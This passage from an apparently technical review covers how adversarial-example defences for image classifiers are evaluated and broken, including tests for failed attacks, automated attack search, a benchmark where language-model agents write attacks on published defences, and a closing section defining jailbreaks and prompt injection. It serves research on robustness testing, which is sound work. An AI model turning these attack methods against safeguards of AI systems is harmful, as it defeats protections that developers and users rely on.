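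They acknowledge a more serious limitation, that all the attacks in their pool use gradients. On a model that masks its gradients, every attack could fail and the whole curve would be too high. AutoAttack guards against this by including Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. A curve is therefore more informative for comparing models with usable gradients, while AutoAttack is safer for an unfamiliar defence.

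### Images that people misread too

The standard budgets rest on the assumption that no allowed change alters what an image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this on the model that had set their 73.71% record. Under AutoAttack, it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, including about 632 that it got wrong without any change. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can process images, labelled the attacked versions of these images and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions.

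The people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and each did at least 21% worse than on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one rater did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most raters gave the same wrong label as the model. The others no longer showed any clear object.

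The benchmark always counts the original label as correct, so a model can reach 100% robust accuracy only if it answers "horse" even when the altered image looks like something else to people. A model that got only the 727 invalid images wrong would score 92.73%. Accuracy under attack is still a valid upper bound on robust accuracy as the benchmark defines it, but part of the gap to 100% comes from the benchmark rather than the model.

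Removing the invalid images raises the model's accuracy to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%. The model's new figure isn't comparable with other leaderboard entries, because this model had misclassified all 727 removed images. Another model might have classified some of them correctly and would then gain less from their removal.

Bartoldson and colleagues also extrapolated from the models they had trained and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited training data of perfect quality. This matches human accuracy, which they see as support for a real limit. The two estimates come from very different methods, but the agreement could be partly a coincidence, because the extrapolation goes far beyond the data. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with slightly over 10²¹ for their best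 model.

The human estimate is also rough. Three raters from the research team are a small and possibly biased sample, and they misread more than a tenth of the unaltered versions, so some images may have been unclear before the attack. On the other hand, AutoAttack searched for changes that fool the model, and an attack designed to fool people might make more images unrecognisable. The problem may grow as models improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Gaziv and colleagues (2023), who found that adversarial examples fool people more easily when the attacked network was trained to be robust.

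## Tests that detect a failed attack

A better attack can reveal that an earlier one failed, but someone has to design it first. Testers can often detect the failure sooner by looking for behaviour that an effective attack would not show, or by running the attack on a task whose answer they already know.

### Checks on an attack's behaviour

Carlini and colleagues compiled a checklist for detecting failed attacks. They included each item because it would have exposed flaws in several published evaluations. Three of the checks require little more than extra runs.

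An attack with an unlimited budget must reduce accuracy to zero. It can always cause a misclassification by changing the image enough, so if the model still classifies some images correctly, the attack isn't working. Accuracy must also never rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. But an attack can pass the unlimited-budget test and still miss adversarial examples within the real budget. In the networks of Zhou and colleagues, which contain hidden adversarial examples, an unlimited attack could move to a distant input of another class without finding the thin region around a planted example.

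Doubling the number of steps in an attack should barely lower the model's accuracy. If accuracy keeps falling, the tester stopped the attack too early. Carlini and colleagues estimate that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, although they cite one case that took a million. They see few realistic situations where an attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. Doubling the steps doesn't reveal an attack that is stuck. Rajhans and Khawarev's ZOO attack on decision trees, for example, gave the same result after 20 steps as after 200.

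A white-box attack should do at least as well as a black-box attack, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. If the black-box attack does better, that is strong evidence of gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the attacks image by image and looking for what the images broken only by the black-box attack have in common. This comparison can't detect a failed white-box attack if the black-box attack fails too. In 2019, models with random components were the most common kind to defeat the existing gradient-free attacks.

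The checklist also recommends an attack that uses only the predicted label, such as the Boundary Attack, which starts from a misclassified input and moves along the edge of the misclassified region. It needs many more queries, but a defence has fewer ways to disrupt it by accident. AutoAttack does not include a label-only attack. Such an attack might have exposed the dummy-class defence DUCAT, because it does not use the logits, which are misleading in DUCAT.

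Another simple check is whether an attack with many steps beats one with a single step. Rajhans and Khawarev's PGD failed this check at its smallest step sizes. If random changes within the budget break images that the attack could not, the attack can be improved. For a defence with random components, the tester can fix the random draws and attack the resulting model. If that fails too, the attack probably has a fault unrelated to the randomness.

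### Why a completed checklist is not enough

Carlini and colleagues warn that their items are "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect some completely ineffective defences to satisfy all of them, and they note that the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defences at the time, does not satisfy every item.

Researchers nevertheless began to treat a shorter list of five common signs of gradient masking as a conclusive test. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) studies defences that add random noise inside the network. It gives a counterexample showing that gradient masking can be the main source of a defence's apparent robustness even when none of these signs appear.

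*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that checklists mostly give yes-or-no answers and reveal little about how the loss has changed. It proposes graded measures of gradient masking that take little computation and don't require an attack designed for the particular defence.

A plot of the loss around an image can also help detect a failed attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) examined a defence that processes its inputs at random and found an extremely spiky loss with many local optima. With the random choices fixed, the loss became much smoother but still had a significant local optimum. The randomness therefore explained much of the difficulty of attacking the defence but not all of it, so averaging over random draws might not have been enough for an attack to succeed. The paper concludes that this plot and one other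 existing test would have given strong evidence against the defence's original evaluation. A smooth plot would be weaker evidence that an evaluation is sound, because it covers only a small slice of a space with thousands of dimensions.

### Six indicators of attack failure

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned checks of this kind into six automated measurements, each corresponding to a fault and its remedy.

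| Indicator | When it triggers | Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the computer cannot calculate it | A component has no usable slope, or the numbers are unstable | Replace the component's slope, as in BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies strongly between neighbouring points | Gradients are random or noisy | Average over many draws, as in EOT |
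| Silent success | The search passed through an adversarial example but returned a harmless point | The attack's code has a bug | Return the best point found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The loss was still improving at the end | Too few steps or a poor step size | Tune both |
| Transfer failure | The result fools the model that the attack worked on, but not the full defence | The attack ignores part of the defence | Attack the full defence with a suitable loss |
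| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a budget | The search gets stuck in a bad local optimum | Change the loss |

To measure unstable predictions, the program computes the loss L₀ at the image and the losses L₁ to L₁₀₀ at 100 random points very close to it. The variability is

V = (1/100) · Σᵢ |L₀ − Lᵢ| / |L₀|

with a maximum of 1, and the indicator triggers at 0.1. If the loss is 2.0 at the image and differs from this by 0.35 on average at the neighbouring points, V is 0.175 and the indicator triggers.

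To detect incomplete optimisation, the program records the best loss found up to each step. It divides the improvement over the last ten steps by the improvement over the whole run, and the indicator triggers if the result is at least 1%. If the best loss improved by 4.0 in total and by 0.2 in the last ten steps, the result is 5%, so the attack needs more steps or a better step size. In an attack with only ten steps, the indicator triggers whenever the attack makes any progress, because the last ten steps are the whole run.

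Pintor and colleagues were the first to describe silent success, which they found in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python attack libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks). The code returned the last point of the search even if an earlier one had fooled the model. A related problem is that AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, which misleads testers who build examples on one model and try them on another.

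Pintor and colleagues first check for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions on ten images, because running the full attack is pointless until the tester has fixed those faults. After the attack, they check for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure, and repeat the attack on the affected images. If these checks find no problem and the attack still fails, they run it on ten images with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

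### The indicators on seven defences

Pintor and colleagues repeated the original tests of seven defences on 100 images each, then applied the remedies. For JPEG compression, the table shows the attack that the defence's developers ran on the undefended network after a direct attack failed because it had no gradient to use.

| Defence | Original attack | Indicators triggered | After remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
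| Defensive distillation | 95% | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 0% |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | 48% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 0% |
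| Detector based on local instability | 77% | Incomplete optimisation, transfer failure, unconstrained failure | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | Transfer failure | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 3% |

Most of the repairs were small. For the ensemble of diverse networks, Pintor and colleagues only raised the number of PGD steps from 10 to 100. The original attack on the local-instability detector left out the sign rule, so tiny gradients hardly moved the image. Restoring the rule and doubling the steps to 100 fixed the attack. On k-Winners-Take-All, the library bug made PGD discard an adversarial example for 23% of the images.

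Deep neural rejection adds an output for suspicious images, where the attack had sometimes got trapped. Nobody had broken this defence before, and four members of Pintor's team had helped develop it.

No indicator triggered on either control, an undefended network with 0% accuracy under attack and an adversarially trained one with 48%. However, the test of the indicators was fairly easy. Pintor and colleagues chose most of the defences because their evaluations were known to be wrong, and they set the thresholds using the same models. They report that any threshold between 0.1 and 0.3 would have separated noisy models from the others, so the exact value mattered little here, but a new defence could fall within that range.

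For k-Winners-Take-All, two indicators still triggered on a few images after the repairs. These warnings were justified, because Tramèr and colleagues had reduced accuracy on this defence almost to zero by using ten times as many points in the average.

Attacks that triggered no indicator also missed some adversarial examples. Against defensive distillation, the repaired attack failed on one image in 100, but Auto-PGD with the DLR loss succeeded on all of them. Against the detector based on local instability, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy failed on three images and the repaired attack failed on one. These errors are small, but they confirm Pintor and colleagues' warning that a stronger attack may exist even when no indicator triggers.

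### Warnings on adversarially trained models

Pintor and colleagues also ran Auto-PGD on six recent robust models. Without a budget, the attack failed on at least two of ten images for every model, and on all ten for a model by Stutz and colleagues that had 90% accuracy under attack. Pintor and colleagues concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable.

Other results support this conclusion better for some models than for others. Ding and colleagues' model, one of the six, uses MMA training. Its accuracy was 47% and 49% under two versions of Auto-PGD. A warning was appropriate because the full AutoAttack gives a much lower figure on such a model. On Carmon and colleagues' model, Auto-PGD left accuracies of 59% and 55% on 100 images, close to AutoAttack's result of about 60%. The indicator nevertheless triggered on more images for this model than for the MMA model.

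An attack can fail when the perturbation budget is removed and still give a fairly accurate robustness figure at 8/255, because the unlimited search covers a much larger region and may meet flat areas or local optima that the allowed region does not contain. This failure is a good reason to try a different loss, but it doesn't show how wrong the original figure is.

### Planting adversarial examples

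Carlini and colleagues had recommended trying new attacks on models built to be vulnerable. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this with a modified copy of the defended model itself. Their binarisation test gives the copy an adversarial example for every image, so an attack that doesn't find one must have failed. For each image, it works as follows:

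1. Draw 999 random points well inside the allowed region. Add the original image to this group, and label all of them "inside".
2. Draw one random corner of the allowed region, where every brightness value has changed by the full budget. Label it "corner".
3. Run all the points through the defended network up to its last layer, and record the numbers that reach that layer.
4. Train a new last layer that separates "inside" from "corner" without any error. If this is impossible, skip the image.
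5. Scale the new layer's logits to the range of the original ones, and move the decision boundary very close to the corner point.
6. Run the original attack on the new two-label model, starting from the original image. The attack succeeds if it finds any allowed change that the model labels "corner".

Suppose the last layer receives a single number, which is between 0.1 and 0.6 for the inside points and 0.9 for the corner point. The new layer could then output "corner" whenever the number exceeds 0.89. An attack has to raise the number from its value at the original image to above 0.89 through the same layers as in the original test, so any gradient masking in those layers is still present.

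The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. The tester can make the test harder by drawing more inside points or by moving the boundary closer to the corner point. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version, making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds, and then comparing the attack with random changes. This comparison is essential because the tester has some freedom to choose a version that the attack passes, and passing shows little if random changes succeed almost as often.

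Defenses with a detector need two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted point must be one that the detector doesn't flag. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass, because the detector was tuned for another task and may flag few points in this one. In the inverted version, the attack must find a point that the detector flags. An attack that handles the detector properly should pass both versions.

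### How many published evaluations failed

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 defences from the literature, using 512 CIFAR-10 images. The original attacks on 11 of the defences failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of these 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two.

One of the two was a defence by Sarkar and colleagues, with a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%. The attack used in its original evaluation found the planted example for only 4% of the images. This result led Zimmermann and colleagues to a bug in the code that let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After they fixed the bug and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 1.0 on the test and reduced the defence's accuracy to at most 1%.

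The other was a detector by Yang and colleagues with a reported accuracy of 99%. The original attack did not take the detector into account and scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. A new attack, which also matched the internal features of a normal image, scored 0.99 and reduced accuracy to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, by Sen and colleagues, the attack tried to move each image away from the model's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test can't detect this, because the two-label model starts with the correct label for every image. This fault would go away if the evaluation counted every image that the model already gets wrong as a failure, as the definition of robust accuracy requires. In the other, by Zhang and Wang, random changes found the planted region for more than 75% of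 the images. The test was still too easy with 9,999 inside points.

An attack can score low on the test even when its accuracy figure is close to correct. Four of the improved attacks also failed the test, although they had broken the defences they targeted. On a defence by Mustafa and colleagues, accuracy was 32.32% under the original PGD attack, 8.16% under Auto-PGD and 0.71% under FAB. As Zimmermann and colleagues made the test harder, PGD and Auto-PGD scored lower, while FAB still found every planted example. Auto-PGD was strong enough to refute the defence's claim but not to measure its robustness accurately.

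The test also replaces the original last layer, so it can miss faults there. DUCAT's dummy classes are in that layer, so a standard attack could find the planted examples in a copy without them and still fail on the real defence. Zimmermann and colleagues advise testers to rebuild any unusual last layer in the copy, and did so themselves for an ensemble and for a classifier that compares features with fixed targets. AutoAttack cannot run unchanged on the copy, because its DLR loss needs more than two labels and the copy has only two.

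### Comparing attacks under equal budgets

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compares attacks with one another instead of checking a single evaluation. Developers often compare a new attack with older ones that had different settings or less computation. AttackBench gives every attack the same maximum number of forward and backward passes through the model. Its optimality measure compares an attack's robust accuracy curve with one that combines the best results of all the attacks, similar to the score of Scionis and colleagues.

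The comparison covered more than 100 attack implementations in over 800 configurations, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. Only a few attacks outperformed the others, and bugs kept many implementations from finding better solutions or from running at all. An attack's name is therefore not enough to judge its strength, so testers should also report the library and version they used.

### Reading robustness from the path of an attack

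Some researchers also study the path that PGD takes through the allowed region. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) tested whether these paths indicate how robust a model is. Durgule trained a small network in three ways on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, and measured accuracy under 20 steps of PGD with three restarts.

| Training | Clean | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 |
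|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

For 3,000 correctly classified images per model, Durgule recorded the loss at each step, the similarity between successive gradients, and the step at which the label first changed. The two adversarially trained models had similar loss curves, with average final losses of 0.388 and 0.440. He concludes that the loss along the path doesn't reliably indicate robustness, because the two models differ in accuracy by almost 60 percentage points at a budget of 0.2.

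But the published curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the models' accuracies differ by only 2.3 points. Similar losses are expected at that budget, so they don't support his conclusion.

The gradients are better evidence. At the first step, the similarity between successive gradients (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated) averaged 0.758 for the model trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. Two models with nearly the same accuracy at this budget can therefore have very different paths, so a steady gradient direction is a poor measure of robustness.

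Durgule found that the step of first failure separated the models most clearly. This measure partly repeats the accuracy figure, since the share of images that never fail is the accuracy under that attack. The accuracies in the table imply that the two adversarially trained models should still classify about 85% and 89% of their correctly classified images correctly at a budget of 0.1, so they can't differ much in this respect either.

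The study tested one small network and did not use AutoAttack. It also included no model known to mask its gradients, so it doesn't show whether the path can reveal a failed attack. Pintor and colleagues' measure of incomplete optimisation also uses the path, but only to detect a search that stopped too early.

### How much a passed test is worth

All these tests check for something a good attack should do, such as find a planted example or reach a point where more steps don't help. An attack that fails a test is inadequate or at least suspect. A weak attack can still pass, so passing doesn't prove that the attack is adequate.

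The value of a pass depends on how many evaluations are flawed to begin with. In Zimmermann and colleagues' sample, two of 13 flawed evaluations passed the binarisation test. Suppose that this rate holds in general and that sound evaluations always pass. If half of all new evaluations are flawed, the chance of a flaw after a pass is

(0.5 · 2/13) / (0.5 · 2/13 + 0.5) = 13%

If 90% of evaluations are flawed, one that passes the test still has a 58% chance of being flawed. This figure is only illustrative, because it rests on a small sample of 13 selected defences and some sound evaluations might fail the test.

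The tests also differ in the faults they can detect, so passing several is better evidence than passing one. The binarisation test works with any kind of attack and can expose a fault that nobody has described before, as it did with the changing statistics in Sarkar and colleagues' code. The indicators detect only known faults of gradient attacks, but they suggest how to fix them.

DUCAT shows why a tester might need both the binarisation test and the transfer-failure indicator. The binarisation test would miss the overestimate if its copy of the model had no dummy classes. The indicator should still trigger if the tester treats the network without the step that converts dummy labels as the model under attack, because the attack changes that network's output but not the final label.

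## Attacks chosen by algorithms and written by AI agents

When a test shows that an attack has failed, someone still has to build a better one. Tramèr and colleagues did this by hand for thirteen defences. Much of this work involves trying known losses, step counts and gradient substitutes until a combination works, which a program can also do. Since 2020, researchers have automated the choice among existing attack components, and more recently have asked language models to write whole attacks.

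### Chains of existing attacks

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Composite Adversarial Attacks*, searched for the best order in which to run known attacks. Each attack in their chain starts from the image the previous attack produced, so an early attack can bring the image close to the decision boundary and a later one can push it across. Before each new attack, a projection keeps the accumulated change within the perturbation budget.

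For each place in the chain, the search chooses an attack, one of eight limits on the size of the change it may make, and one of eight step counts. The l-infinity pool has six attacks and an option that does nothing, so each place has 7 × 8 × 8 = 448 settings, and a chain of three has about 90 million. Mao and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which starts with random chains, then recombines and alters them, favouring those that leave the model with low accuracy after few gradient computations. For CIFAR-10, they searched on 4,000 training images and measured the result on the 10,000 test images.

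Mao and colleagues report that their attack is six times faster than AutoAttack, but its gain in strength is small on adversarially trained models. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) later included results for both attacks on 13 CIFAR-10 models. Accuracy under Mao and colleagues' attack was at most 0.15 percentage points lower than under AutoAttack, and on two models it was slightly higher.

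Chaining helps more when the attacks change an image in different ways. Mao and colleagues found that running FGSM after a spatial attack, which shifts or rotates the image, gave an error rate 26% higher than running the two separately and counting a success if either one worked. But the chain applies both changes to the same image, so part of the gain may come from allowing a larger total change.

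### Ensembles built one attack at a time

AutoAE, the method of Liu, Peng and Tang, runs its attacks separately, as AutoAttack does. It builds its set of attacks step by step, each time adding the attack and number of steps that break the most new images per step. An invented example with 1,000 images shows how this works:

| Attack | Steps | Images broken | New images once A is in the set | New images per step |
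|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 400 | | |
| B | 100 | 380 | 20 | 0.2 |
| C | 200 | 300 | 80 | 0.4 |

AutoAE picks A first, because it breaks four images per step. It then picks C, although B breaks more images on its own.

An attack added to a set of attacks never breaks more new images than it would if added to only part of that set. Liu, Peng and Tang use this to prove that their method, AutoAE, breaks at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as many images as the best possible set from the same pool could break in the same number of steps. If the best set breaks 500 images, AutoAE will break at least 316. The guarantee applies only to the model and images used to build the set, and it does not cover attacks outside the pool.

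They built one set for the l-infinity limit and one for the l2 limit, each on a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, with at most 1,000 steps in total. This took about half as many GPU hours as Mao and colleagues' search. They then ran both sets unchanged on 45 leading RobustBench models and report a new lowest accuracy for 29 of them. On 20 CIFAR-10 models under the l-infinity limit, accuracy was always lower than under AutoAttack, but only by 0.08 points on average (eight images in 10,000) and 0.46 at most.

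### Spending steps where they help

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) present Adaptive Auto Attack in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*. The method changes the starting points and the choice of images during the test, rather than searching over losses or sequences of attacks.

Adaptive Auto Attack chooses its starting points by building on the method of Tashiro and colleagues, which pushes each start towards a random combination of logits. Liu, Cheng and colleagues recorded which combinations led to adversarial examples on 11 defended models and found a different bias on each model. On some models, the successful starts tended to lower the right label's logit and raise the logit of the wrong label that the model eventually predicted. On others, they raised the right label's logit, which Liu, Cheng and colleagues suspect is a sign of gradient masking.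 The attack therefore uses random combinations in its first run and favours the successful directions in later runs.

Before each new run, it also ranks the images it has not yet broken by their loss and abandons those with the lowest losses. The abandoned share grows from run to run, which leaves more steps for the rest. On five models, images that an attack could break within 2,000 steps usually had higher losses than the others well before they broke.

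Liu, Cheng and colleagues report that their attack reduced accuracy further than existing methods on all of the nearly 50 models they tested, with about a tenth of the iterations on average. It also won a 2021 competition with 1,681 teams. Images that the attack abandons count as robust, so the result is still a valid upper bound on robust accuracy. However, the attack ranks images by their loss, so it could discard the wrong ones on the dummy-class defence DUCAT, where a high margin loss often doesn't mean that an error is near.

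### A search that adapts to the defence

These three methods mostly refine the testing of models that AutoAttack already handles well. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, tried to automate more of the expert's work. Their tool, confusingly named Adaptive AutoAttack, chooses among eight attacks and their settings, and can average gradients over random draws. It also chooses the loss, with logit matching as one option. Finally, it can change the network that the attack works on, either by removing a layer or by applying BPDA to a component. The search proceeds as follows:

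1. Try the possible changes to the network with a standard version of Auto-PGD, and keep the version that is easiest to attack.
2. Run 64 combinations of attack, settings and loss on 100 images. A statistical model picks each combination in light of the earlier results.
3. Run the best 16 on 200 images and the best four of those on 400, then keep the winner.
4. Set aside the images that the winner breaks, and repeat steps 2 and 3 on the rest until there are three attacks.

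Each round takes 11,200 attacks on single images, compared with 640,000 for running all 64 combinations on 10,000 images. An adversarial example counts only if it also fools the original defence.

Yao and colleagues tested 24 defences on CIFAR-10 with one GPU. They gave AutoAttack the same access to BPDA because its gradient attacks would otherwise have failed against some defences. The table shows some of the results.

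| Defence | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under the attack found | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Gowal et al.) | 62.80% | 62.79% | 12.7 hours |
| Input transformations (Guo et al.) | 22.30% | 12.14% | 1.7 hours |
| Detector (Hu et al.) | 6.25% | 3.07% | 8.4 hours |
| Detector (Stutz et al.), three attacks | 77.64% | 39.54% | 4.9 hours |
| Detector (Stutz et al.), eight attacks | 77.64% | 26.87% | 11.0 hours |
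| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training, usual time limit | 64.91% | 63.56% | 3.0 hours |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training, 30 seconds per image | 64.91% | 17.70% | 25.8 hours |

The search beat AutoAttack by 3 to 51 percentage points on ten defences. On five adversarially trained models from RobustBench, the difference was at most 0.08 points. Automation therefore helped most with unusual defences, where a fixed set of attacks is least reliable.

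On the other 14 defences, the attacks found were typically twice as fast as AutoAttack, not counting the time spent finding them. For the model by Gowal and colleagues, the new attack ran in 226 minutes and AutoAttack in 818, but the search took another 761. Searching saves time only if the tester can reuse the attack.

The search sometimes did as well as an expert. Stutz and colleagues had reduced their own detector's accuracy to 31.6% with an adaptive attack and several black-box attacks, and a search for eight attacks reduced it to 26.87%. On Hu and colleagues' detector, the tool found a weak version of PGD that succeeded because it didn't make the network overconfident. This attack reduced accuracy to 3.07%, compared with 0% for Tramèr and colleagues' handmade attack.

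The results for k-Winners-Take-All show how an automated search can mislead. With the usual time limit, the search's figure was within 1.4 points of AutoAttack's, but both were at least 45 points too high. The first result would have given the tester no reason to allow 30 seconds per image. Yao and colleagues also acknowledge that any list of components is incomplete, so experts still have to invent new types of attack.

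### A benchmark for AI agents

A language model that can write and run code isn't limited to such a list. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether agents built on language models can break published defences by themselves. The first version of the paper, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), describes how they collected the defences:

| Stage | Papers left |
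|---|---|
| Ten years of uploads to a large preprint server | 612,495 |
| Possibly about adversarial examples, according to a simple text classifier | just over 10,000 |
| Possibly about defences, according to the language model GPT-4o | 1,652 |
| Certainly a defence, with public code, and different enough from the others | 211 |
| Code that the team could run | 46 |

The 46 papers yielded 51 implementations, because some papers propose several defences and some defences have more than one implementation.

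Most of the 1,652 papers were excluded because they had no public code, weren't about defences, or resembled another entry. Of the 211 that remained, the team got 46 (22%) to run. They gave up on most of the others after a few hours, usually because the code needed outdated software or came without instructions for installing it or training the model. Carlini and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the papers wrong, and more effort would probably have got some of them working. But nobody can re-attack a defence that doesn't run, so the original test remains the only evidence for its published robustness figure.

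The benchmark also has 24 simplified defences from an online course. They implement ideas from the literature in code written to be easy to analyse, like puzzles in computer-security competitions.

### What an agent must produce

An agent can receive the defence's paper and source code, a correct function for running the defence, the perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It must return altered versions of these images that stay within the budget (8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 0.3 for MNIST). It may use any method and any amount of computation. The benchmark then measures the defence's accuracy on the returned images, so an agent can't succeed by just claiming to have found an attack.

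An attack counts as a success if it reduces a defence's accuracy to less than half of its clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on unaltered images. This rule makes some entries practically impossible to break, so even a perfect agent would score below 100%. One such entry is a model trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, whose clean accuracy is 85.4%. A successful attack would have to reduce that to less than 42.7%, but AutoAttack only reduces accuracy to about 53% on a well-known model of this type. The best agent reduced the entry's accuracy to 57.2%, which is a reasonable estimate of its robustness but counts as a failure.

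A successful attack doesn't prove that a defence is ineffective either. Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have used poor settings or simplified versions of some defences.

### Why real code was harder

The conference paper gives these success rates:

| Agent | Simplified defences | Real defences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| All agents together | 87% | 37% |

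The gap between 75% and 79% is only one of the 24 simplified defences. On real code, Opus 4 broke more than twice as many defences as Sonnet 3.5, so results on simplified code are a poor guide to performance on real code. The 13% figure for Sonnet 3.5 is approximate, because the paper's first version gives the model's successes as six of 51 in one place and nine in another.

The agents followed four steps that Carlini and colleagues modelled on how a person would work. Without this structure, three language models given the paper and code wrote no working attack in eight attempts per defence. Up to 30 rounds of debugging raised the best model's total to three. The table shows how far Claude Sonnet 3.7, the best model on real defences in the first version, got with the four steps.

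| Step | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image in a standard format | 31 |
| Make the whole computation differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a useful one-step attack (FGSM) | 13 |
| Extend it to a successful attack with many steps (PGD) | 11 |

Of the 40 failures, 29 happened before the agent had a gradient to follow. In research code, the relevant part may be surrounded by a thousand irrelevant lines. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, an older machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that version doesn't have.

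Other failures occurred because the agent understood the attack poorly. In one case, it replaced a component's missing gradient with a formula based on the sum of the pixels, which gave a gradient that did not point in a useful direction. When a defence masked its gradients in this final stage, the agent never found the remedy.

The two sets contain different defences, so the gap between 87% and 37% doesn't measure the effect of messy code alone. The real set includes several adversarially trained models that no known attack reduces to half of their clean accuracy. Still, the agents struggled with old libraries and missing gradients, which suggests that programming was a large part of the problem.

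### Published breaks and newer models

Researchers had already published successful attacks on some of these defences, and the language models' training data may have included them. For instance, Sonnet 3.5 lowered accuracy on k-Winners-Take-All from 85.0% to 2.0%, but Tramèr and colleagues had published a successful attack on that defence in 2020, so we can't tell from this result alone whether the agent worked out the attack or reproduced it from training data.

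Carlini and colleagues consider contamination a minor concern because the success rates were low and giving a model the published attack paper didn't significantly improve its results. The second reason is better evidence, but both depend on the models' limited ability to use information about attacks. A more capable model could benefit much more from an attack in its training data. Testing models on defences published after their training data ends would better rule out contamination.

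All these results come from models released in 2024 and 2025. A search in October 2026 found no AutoAdvExBench results for models released in 2026. The project's page of agent logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, covers only GPT-4o, o1, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7, including one setup in which another model advised Sonnet 3.5. The 37% therefore probably understates what current agents can do.

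### What stronger agents would change

The main benefit would be cheap, independent re-attacks. In the first version's tests, agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so even the most expensive one could attempt all 75 defences for about $280. RobustBench relies on volunteers for adaptive attacks, but an agent could attack every new defence as it appears. It could perhaps also repair the old code that kept 165 of the 211 papers out of the benchmark.

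An agent's failure to break a defence would still not prove that the defence is robust. For a defence based on a loss called guided complement entropy, five of the six agent setups in the first version produced no result, but the sixth reduced accuracy from 99.6% to 0.6%. A tester who used only one of the other five might have concluded that the defence was robust.

If an agent's success rate is known, its failure to break a defence can help us estimate whether the defence is breakable. Suppose that half of all new defences are breakable. If an agent breaks 37% of the breakable ones, a defence that survives it still has a 39% chance of being breakable. If the agent breaks 95% of them, the chance falls to 5%. This calculation assumes that new defences resemble those used to measure the agent's success rate. As with AutoAttack, developers could also adapt a defence to the agent, and the agent's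 past success rate would then no longer apply.

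## Measuring robustness in language models

AutoAdvExBench needs no human judgment to score an agent, because a short program can check that each altered image stays within the budget and gets a wrong label. Tests of large language models rarely allow such a check. These models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and their developers train them to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce forbidden content despite this training. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads for its user, such as an email, and the model follows them. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which an attack succeeds.

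### What image tests had and text tests lack

*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that robustness is harder to define, achieve and evaluate for language models than for the simpler image problems, which the field had not solved before it moved to language models.

Robustness is hard to measure in language models partly because text is discrete. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't make a word slightly different. A gradient predicts the effect of tiny changes, so it is a poor guide to what happens when one token replaces another. Rando and colleagues describe gradient-guided searches over tokens as extremely inefficient and close to random search, and they note that the best attacks often come from human experts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) cites a well-known attack that takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to choose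 20 tokens, far more queries than AutoAttack needs for an image. Attackers also have no loss function that measures harm, so they maximise something easier to compute, and a high value doesn't guarantee a harmful response.

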